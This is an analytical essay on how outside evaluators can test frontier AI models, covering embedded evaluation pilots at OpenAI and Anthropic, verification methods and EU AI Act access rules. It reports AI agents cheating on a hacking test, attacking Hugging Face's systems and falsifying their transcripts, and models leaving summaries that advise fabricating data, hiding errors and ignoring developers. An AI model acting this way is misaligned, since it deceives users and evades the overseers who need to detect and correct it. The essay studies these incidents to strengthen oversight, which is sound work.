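Most outside testing happens shortly before a model's release, but a model can cause harm earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says more broadly in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important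 barrier to harm.

The details of the incident mostly support Apollo. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test tied to its release would never have taken place. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Apollo's "could not" is harder to defend for Sol, because an evaluator who had given many copies of the final model impossible tasks and a way to communicate might have seen some of the same behaviour.

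Training can also reveal behaviour that is easy to miss in a finished product. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, it had caught the model writing advice to hide errors from users. The advice appeared in "compaction summaries", which condense an agent's earlier work when it runs out of room for text during a long task. These summaries normally help the same model continue the same task, although headlines called the advice notes to "future versions".

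Infobae's *OpenAI descubre que sus modelos de IA dejaban notas a sus sucesores* (2026) describes an agent that was building a financial model and could not find the historical figures the user wanted. In its summary, it proposed making up plausible figures for 2024 and advised its successor to disclose this only if asked, and otherwise to reply with just a link to the file. Another agent, compiling a supplier directory, noticed that its labels might not match its sources and advised against mentioning this unless necessary.

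According to IT之家's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), the successors in these two cases did not follow the advice to conceal. A user who saw only the finished work might never have learned that an earlier agent had proposed a deception. OpenAI found the behaviour by monitoring the training run. It then built a dedicated detector, scanned the training data and found 27 summaries with instructions that resembled attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Without the total number of summaries, nobody can calculate a rate.

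An unreleased model in the Astra family also misused its summaries. Сизов's (2026) *OpenAI спіймав своїх моделей на тому, що вони залишали записки наступникам* reports that the model told the successor in one summary to ignore the developers' messages, and in another that it did not answer to companies or governments. These cases were among six incidents from October 2025 to August 2026 that OpenAI had not previously made public, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. OpenAI says it has fixed the specific problem in Sol.

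Apollo also tested Sol. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of such tests, reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. This result does not contradict OpenAI's finding, because Apollo compared Sol with other models and looked for a much more serious danger. But someone who read only Apollo's result would not know about the summaries.

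### What checkpoints and training data could add

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training run as well as the finished model. It argues that a model with dangerous goals could escape detection only if it chose carefully when to misbehave and nobody could understand its reasoning well enough to see the danger. At an earlier checkpoint, one of these conditions might not yet hold. For example, the model's reasoning might still include open statements of its goals, which further training would later remove.

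Evaluators could look for this without seeing any training data. They could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on several checkpoints, much as CMIP gives climate centres a common experiment, and then read the full results, including the reasoning. They would learn more if they could question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers.

Evaluators who can test each checkpoint still learn only how it behaves in their tests. Suppose a checkpoint pretends to agree with its developers so that they will not change it. If it did the same on the training tasks and scored well, training repeatedly rewarded the pretence. To find out, an evaluator needs the transcripts and scores from training. These may also help show whether the cause is a faulty set of examples, which is fairly easy to remove, or a general incentive spread over hundreds of training tasks, which is not. Apollo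 expects developers to be under pressure to favour the explanation that is easier to fix.

This case for records is still largely theoretical. Apollo is very uncertain whether dangerous scheming would be easier to detect during training, and it knows of no model that has developed such scheming outside an experiment. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself. But the summaries OpenAI found show that training records can contain milder warning signs.

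In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that developers should be able to support. One is that strong tests find no tendency in the model to subvert its developers, which an outsider could check by questioning the model. Two others are that training did not encourage subversion and that the model never attempted it while working inside the company. These claims are about past events, so an outsider would need records of training and of the model's internal use. The fourth is that anyone monitoring the model would notice subversive reasoning. To check this, an outsider would need both tests and a record of whether training had shaped the chain of thought.

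### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Investigators need logs from the time of an incident to find out why it happened. In the Hugging Face case, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

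OpenAI provided two main collections of data. One held more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and began discussing how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

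Hugging Face had inferred on its own, without access to the agents' reasoning, that they had come to steal the solutions to the test. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a computer the agents had used.

METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Both accounts describe cheating, but they call for different precautions. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have the flags and want to fool the scorer.

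The logs also showed that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. An evaluator who saw just one agent's final result would have found only another failed hacking task.

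Logs of a model's reasoning also need checking against other evidence. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Anthropic investigated and found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to disregard or misinterpret this evidence. Someone who read only the chain of thought might have accepted the model's account.

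### How far can outsiders trust the records?

One objection to relying on records is that the developer chooses which ones to hand over. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could easily have missed agents that helped on the message board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then revised its report substantially.

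Investigators can partly check for omissions by comparing separate records. METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. If OpenAI had withheld many agents' transcripts, many messages would have had no match. METR concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Matching all 100 messages would put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the missing share. The check could not cover conversations that the agents held elsewhere, and OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

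Some agents had also tampered with the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in doing so, because they expected the scorer to read the transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some recorded actions differed from what the agent had done. For example, one transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials. METR acknowledged that it could have missed more convincing ones, and its automated search missed at least one agent that METR knew had tampered.

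The amount of material is another obstacle. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were two million tokens long, and many were longer, one person reading at normal speed would need about 65 working years to finish them. METR therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but admit they often had to defer to the AI.

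This was risky. One AI reader left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

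These weaknesses matter less for the existence of the message board, the attack and the falsified records, which METR could confirm from particular messages and transcripts. Its percentages and its account of the agents' usual goals depend more on the AI readers' judgement. In future investigations, outsiders could check that judgement by having people read a random sample of the same transcripts and counting how often they disagree with the AI readers.

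Readers of the published report have less information than METR had. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but stands by its findings.

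The largest gap in the investigation is how the behaviour arose in training, which METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out. METR had earlier called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and The Decoder reports that it acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, which OpenAI agreed to in November 2026. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers.

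## Can a developer give deeper access and keep control of its model?

A developer can let outsiders examine a model closely without giving them a copy, by having them read its activations on the developer's own computers. Giving evaluators a copy of the weights creates a second place from which thieves could steal them. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that it used to query public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the potential loss would have been much greater if those systems had held a frontier model.

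A developer can give evaluators deeper access without handing over its model. It can run agreed measurements itself and publish the results, run the evaluators' experiments for them through a restricted interface, use secure hardware or cryptography to prove how it ran a test, or bring the evaluators into its offices. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are relying mainly on office visits, on very different terms.

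### Publishing standard internal measurements

The closest match to CMIP would be an agreement that every developer take the same measurements inside its own model and publish the results. Nobody outside the developer would have access to the model, and the work would require little beyond staff time and some computing.

Agreeing on what to measure would be harder than it was for climate scientists. The temperature at a given height means the same thing in every climate model, but the 4,000th activation in the 30th layer of one language model has no counterpart in another. A common standard would therefore have to specify a procedure. Each developer might give its model the same 2,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and train a simple classifier on the activations from 1,000 of them. It would then publish the share of the other 1,000 that the classifier sorted correctly.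 Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 95% would mean that the model's activations differ clearly between tests and real use. The standard would also have to say which layers to use, or developers could pick the one with the most flattering result.

OpenAI took a small step in this direction in November 2026, when it released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called the release an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. To calculate it, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that came next in the text:

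perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give lower perplexity. A series of perplexity figures can help outsiders judge how fast a company's models are improving, including unreleased ones.

Comparing perplexity between companies takes more care, because each company's software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same 1,000-character passage a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The first divides it into 250 tokens, so its perplexity is 2^(500/250), or 4. The second divides it into 200, so its perplexity is 2^(500/200), or about 5.7, which looks worse even though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the 500 bits by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same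 score, 0.5 bits per character. Developers would also have to use the same passage, one that none of their models had seen in training. CMIP settles such matters in its data request before anyone runs an experiment.

Even a well-standardised perplexity score would provide little evidence about safety, because it is an average over many tokens. A model that deceives its users once in a million conversations would have almost the same score as one that never does.

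Anthropic's published score for evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2 bears more directly on safety. But Anthropic designed the method, ran it and graded the results with its own tools, and readers have no data to reanalyse. Published scores like this are most useful for following trends at one company. Comparing companies would require a shared definition and someone to check that each developer had followed it.

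### Running experiments behind an interface

A developer can also let evaluators run experiments of their own design on its computers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access. The evaluators send the developer a program that, for example, steers the model away from a certain pattern and records what the model does. The developer's computers run the program on the model, check the results for anything confidential and send them back. Retraining can work the same way, on a temporary copy of the model that the developer deletes afterwards.

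The main protection is a limit on how much data the interface can release. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the limit is one gigabyte a day. Someone who found a way to send the weights out through the interface would still need about 1,000 days to copy them all.

Such a limit would also affect honest evaluators. If each of the model's 100 layers computes 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, then the activations for a single answer of 1,000 tokens take up two gigabytes:

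10,000 × 2 bytes × 1,000 tokens × 100 layers = 2 billion bytes

The evaluators could not download them within a day, so they would have to analyse them on the developer's side and take away only a summary, such as a classifier's accuracy. This is enough for most of the experiments in AuditBench and for suppressing evaluation awareness, but it makes browsing harder, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may need to browse.

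The software that serves a model to customers discards activations as soon as it has used them, so the developer would have to pay for engineers and computing to build and maintain a separate system. Evaluators also take a risk, because the developer can see the programs and questions they submit and could train its next model on those questions.

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, is about to try something close to this at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will use their own software platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They will work inside OpenAI, so the arrangement relies on trusted people as well as a restricted system. OpenAI also did something similar when it retrained gpt-oss and SecureBio helped test the result, but OpenAI chose the training examples and was about to publish the original model's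 weights anyway.

### Testing a model that stays hidden

A government may not want a company to read its questions about biological weapons, and the company may not want to hand over its weights. Secure hardware offers a way to run the test while keeping both secret. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted. The processor calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of everything it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the machine is running the software they agreed on, and only then release the keys to decrypt their material. After the test, the machine releases only the score.

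The extra computing need not slow a model much. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues tested language models with up to 70 billion weights on Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests. A frontier model runs on many processors at once, so the developer would also have to protect the traffic between them. Physical control is a larger difficulty, because someone who can open the machine may be able to extract the built-in key and forge the signature. If the machine is in the developer's own data centre, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to do this, even though the signature was meant to be a check on the developer. The evaluator and developer could put the machine at a neutral site, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights there.

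A cryptographic proof avoids trust in the hardware. Before the test, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, a short number that would change if any weight did. With each answer, it supplies a proof of a statement like this:

this answer is the result of running the model on this input with weights whose fingerprint is c

The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights, but producing one takes a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a test with 10,000 answers would take the same machine 104 days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single proof for a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. Newer methods may well be faster,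 but at these speeds it would be impractical to prove every answer from a frontier model.

An evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The developer would first hand over all 10,000 answers, so that it could not change them later, and the evaluator would then pick 50. If the developer had faked a tenth of the answers, the chance that all 50 were genuine would be:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A developer that faked only ten answers would probably not be caught, but ten answers would seldom change a test's result.

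Secure hardware and proofs both work well against substitution, which researchers found among resellers of GPT-5 and Gemini. They can show that the tested model matches the fingerprint the developer published and, if the developer also supplies proofs for its public service, that customers get the same model. Neither can show that the test was any good or that the model did not recognise that it was being tested. They would help a little with records, because a developer that published a fingerprint of its training logs each week could not secretly alter them later, though it could still leave things out. When AISI, METR and Apollo have tested frontier models, they have had to trust the developer to give them the right model.

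### METR's team at Anthropic

Letting evaluators work inside the company protects the weights through more familiar means, such as contracts, company computers and locked doors. It also suits questions that no fixed measurement can answer, because evaluators on site can follow up on a strange result, ask the engineer responsible and look at the records the same afternoon.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access in stages. When METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports in 2025, it received some existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of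 Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, where the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in text. The chain of thought would then be weaker evidence, and an evaluator who knew nothing of the design might not realise this.

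METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. In return, the six staff have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

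METR is the only organisation in the highest of the three tiers in Anthropic's scheme:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

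According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything it knows about its models' safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see the material in confidence can instead give the public reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of the company, to see how it trained and safeguarded its models, and to be free to publish.

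Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank does not choose its examiners. Experts who spoke to Reuters raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters also reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

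METR's finances offer it some protection against pressure. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Although it does not need Anthropic's money, it still depends on Anthropic to keep inviting it.

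### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Models and checkpoints, training data and rewards, monitoring records, selected staff |
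| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models, some of those tests, many old transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | OpenAI's models and Goodfire's own platform |

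OpenAI says the reason for the pilots is that public reports by independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. It also hopes the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement six AI companies signed in September.

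METR's assignment gives it the most freedom over method. Within the chosen training run, it can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to do next. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote that month that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

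Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can read the full chains of thought of OpenAI's models and ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will report what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

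Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The second restriction would leave a serious gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an internal-only model. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to it. The committee could act on a warning, but outsiders would have no way to check its response.

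Goodfire's role is the least like an independent audit. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

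### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot comes closest to the claim-by-claim approach that safety questions seem to require. Its six staff will spend four months testing the four claims that Apollo thinks developers should be able to support. All four concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions or weakening their control. The table matches each claim with the material that bears on it most directly, drawing on OpenAI's list and on the terms in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*:

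| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training code and data, attempts from reinforcement learning with their reasoning and rewards, checkpoints, records of how staff intervened |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of OpenAI's tests, and Apollo's own tests of public and unreleased models |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged |
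| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Chains of thought, monitoring systems, and records of whether training shaped the reasoning |

The value of the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI's monitors have flagged no attempts at subversion. If they catch 90% of attempts, the chance of missing three independent attempts is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so they would probably have flagged at least one if there had been several. If they catch only 20%, the chance of missing all three is 0.8³, or 51%, and the lack of flags is very weak evidence that there were no attempts. Apollo therefore has to find out what share of attempts the monitors catch before it can interpret the lack of flags.

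OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

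Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. For example, an engineer might mention that graders saw chains of thought during one week in May. If Apollo can find this in the training logs, it can report it. If the logs for that week are withheld, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what information is missing.

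Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Both will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

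In September 2026, after Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Many safety researchers believe the November pilots fall well short of that pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

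Her objection is strongest when evaluators don't know what to ask for. An employee who reads the message channels might come across a colleague wondering why a grader's scores had jumped, but an assessor with a list of approved records would already have to suspect the problem to request the right one. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, in which employees can point out what assessors have missed.

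OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This may well be true, but it does not answer the complaint, because access to a few sensitive tools can be useful and still be less than an employee has.

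Judging by the assessors' own accounts, OpenAI has fairly clearly not met the pledge. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise, which was the stronger commitment, and he suspects that the company is retreating from it.

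Some critics doubt that the assessments are independent at all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The argument applies in part to Anthropic, which also picked its evaluators and decided what to exclude, though it gave METR firmer rights to publish.

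Evaluators also face a subtler pressure to soften their reports in the hope of being invited back, which better contracts might not remove. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator who does this. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluation, and Transluce will use it to document its terms. In Bak-Coleman's reading, its conflict-of-interest rules also miss recent jobs at the company, past consulting work and pending job offers. His main example is an invented story about a family business, so it shows how a conflict could slip through but is not evidence that one has. But the worry about future access is realistic. METR admitted that concern about discouraging developers had influenced some of its editing after the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is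 already planning its next visit to OpenAI.

### Can anyone compare the findings?

CMIP's results are comparable because every centre runs the same experiment and reports it in the same way. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't run the same experiments or report in the same way. Comparing their reports could even mislead readers, because evaluators with better access will tend to find more.

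Suppose two companies each have ten serious problems. At the first, evaluators have broad access for a long time, find eight problems and are allowed to describe seven. At the second, a team with six weeks and a short list of documents finds three and can describe two. Counting the problems in the published reports would make the first company look more than three times as bad. A company worried about such comparisons would have a reason to offer less access.

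Evaluators could correct for this if they knew what share of problems they were likely to find. They might estimate it by borrowing from auditing games. The developer, or preferably another outside group, would plant some known faults in a copy of the model or its logs before the evaluators arrived:

estimated number of real problems = problems found ÷ share of planted problems found

If the second team found 30% of the planted faults, its three discoveries would suggest about ten natural faults in all. The estimate would be rough, since planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and with so few discoveries the true total could easily be five or twenty. It would still be fairer than comparing the raw counts of three and eight. Apollo's fourth claim involves a similar check of OpenAI's monitors.

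Differences in access don't undermine every finding. If Apollo shows that training rewarded an OpenAI model for hiding its intentions, that remains true whatever METR was allowed to see at Anthropic. But an absence of findings is not enough to show that one company is safer than another. A report of "no subversion in internal use" may reflect an honest model, weak monitoring or a short visit, and readers need to know the terms of the assessment to judge which. Transluce, Apollo and METR have promised to publish the limits of their assessments, which is valuable in the same way as CMIP's model descriptions, but publishing these limits doesn't make the assessments equivalent.

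Using the same evaluator at several companies would remove some of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest so far to a common exercise at this depth. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with full chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its capabilities were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, like CMIP's phases, rather than timed to product launches. However, each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report, so METR could compare the companies on fuller evidence than its readers could.

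In the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, Bowman and colleagues had no access to internals or records. But they worked with models that anyone could pay to use, so another team could try the same prompts on both companies' products. METR's work inside Anthropic may uncover far more, but other teams can repeat it only if Anthropic invites them.

Developers could combine the two by agreeing on a common core, a short list of questions defined in advance that every embedded team at every company would answer. Examples are what share of training attempts exposed the chain of thought to a grader, or how many agents' actions per million the monitors flagged and how many of those a person reviewed. Each team would then pursue whatever else seemed important at its company. CMIP works in much the same way. Everyone runs eight baseline experiments, and the rest are optional.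 The core would also have to include the terms of access, because a company that showed its evaluators only half of its training runs could otherwise report a lower number than one that showed them all.

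## What access do laws and standards require?

The European Union can order a developer to give almost complete access to its model, including the weights, but only to the European Commission and experts the Commission appoints. For routine outside testing, an EU code of practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access and leaves the two sides to work out what that means. The American accord behind OpenAI's pilots calls on companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but its pledge on auditors doesn't settle how much access they get.

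### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. It lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluate a general-purpose AI model for either of two reasons. The office may need to check that a provider is obeying the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough, or it may want to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which other programs can use the model.)

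The Act therefore names source code, which Google had said in 2021 was never the best thing for auditors to examine, but not the weights, from which they could learn much more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the power took effect, fills this gap. The Commission may request access to the weights and to the computers that run the model, as well as the means to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is using it. That last phrase seems broad enough to cover reading and steering a model's activations. The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

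The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed these additions in draft. It argued that testing through an API alone cannot reveal some serious risks, and that a specific list would spare the Commission long legal battles over what "technical means" covers. The second argument is particularly strong, because a court case could easily outlast the period in which a model is worth testing.

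A less prominent provision lets the Commission set minimum speeds for the access it receives. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs 300,000 conversations without a failure to put a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. If the provider allowed 1,000 conversations an hour, this would take twelve and a half days of continuous testing, but at 50,000 an hour it would take six hours.

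The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. The provider would then find it harder to learn the test questions. But logs also help a company notice when someone is stealing its model, and Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected and what they did as one of the safeguards that make deeper access acceptable. The Commission will have to decide in each case whether a confidential, reliable evaluation or the model's security matters more. It will also have to decide whether "access to model weights" means a copy or only the ability to work with them on the provider's computers.

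### Who does the evaluating

The Commission, not the provider, chooses the examiners. It can appoint independent experts after an open call, from a standing list, or directly from its scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify.

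These rules address the complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, but they could also make experienced evaluators harder to find. METR has agreements with both companies and Apollo has one with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider those contracts before appointing either. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave out many of the people who have examined a frontier developer from the inside.

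A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet, so nobody outside it knows how much of this access it will ask for.

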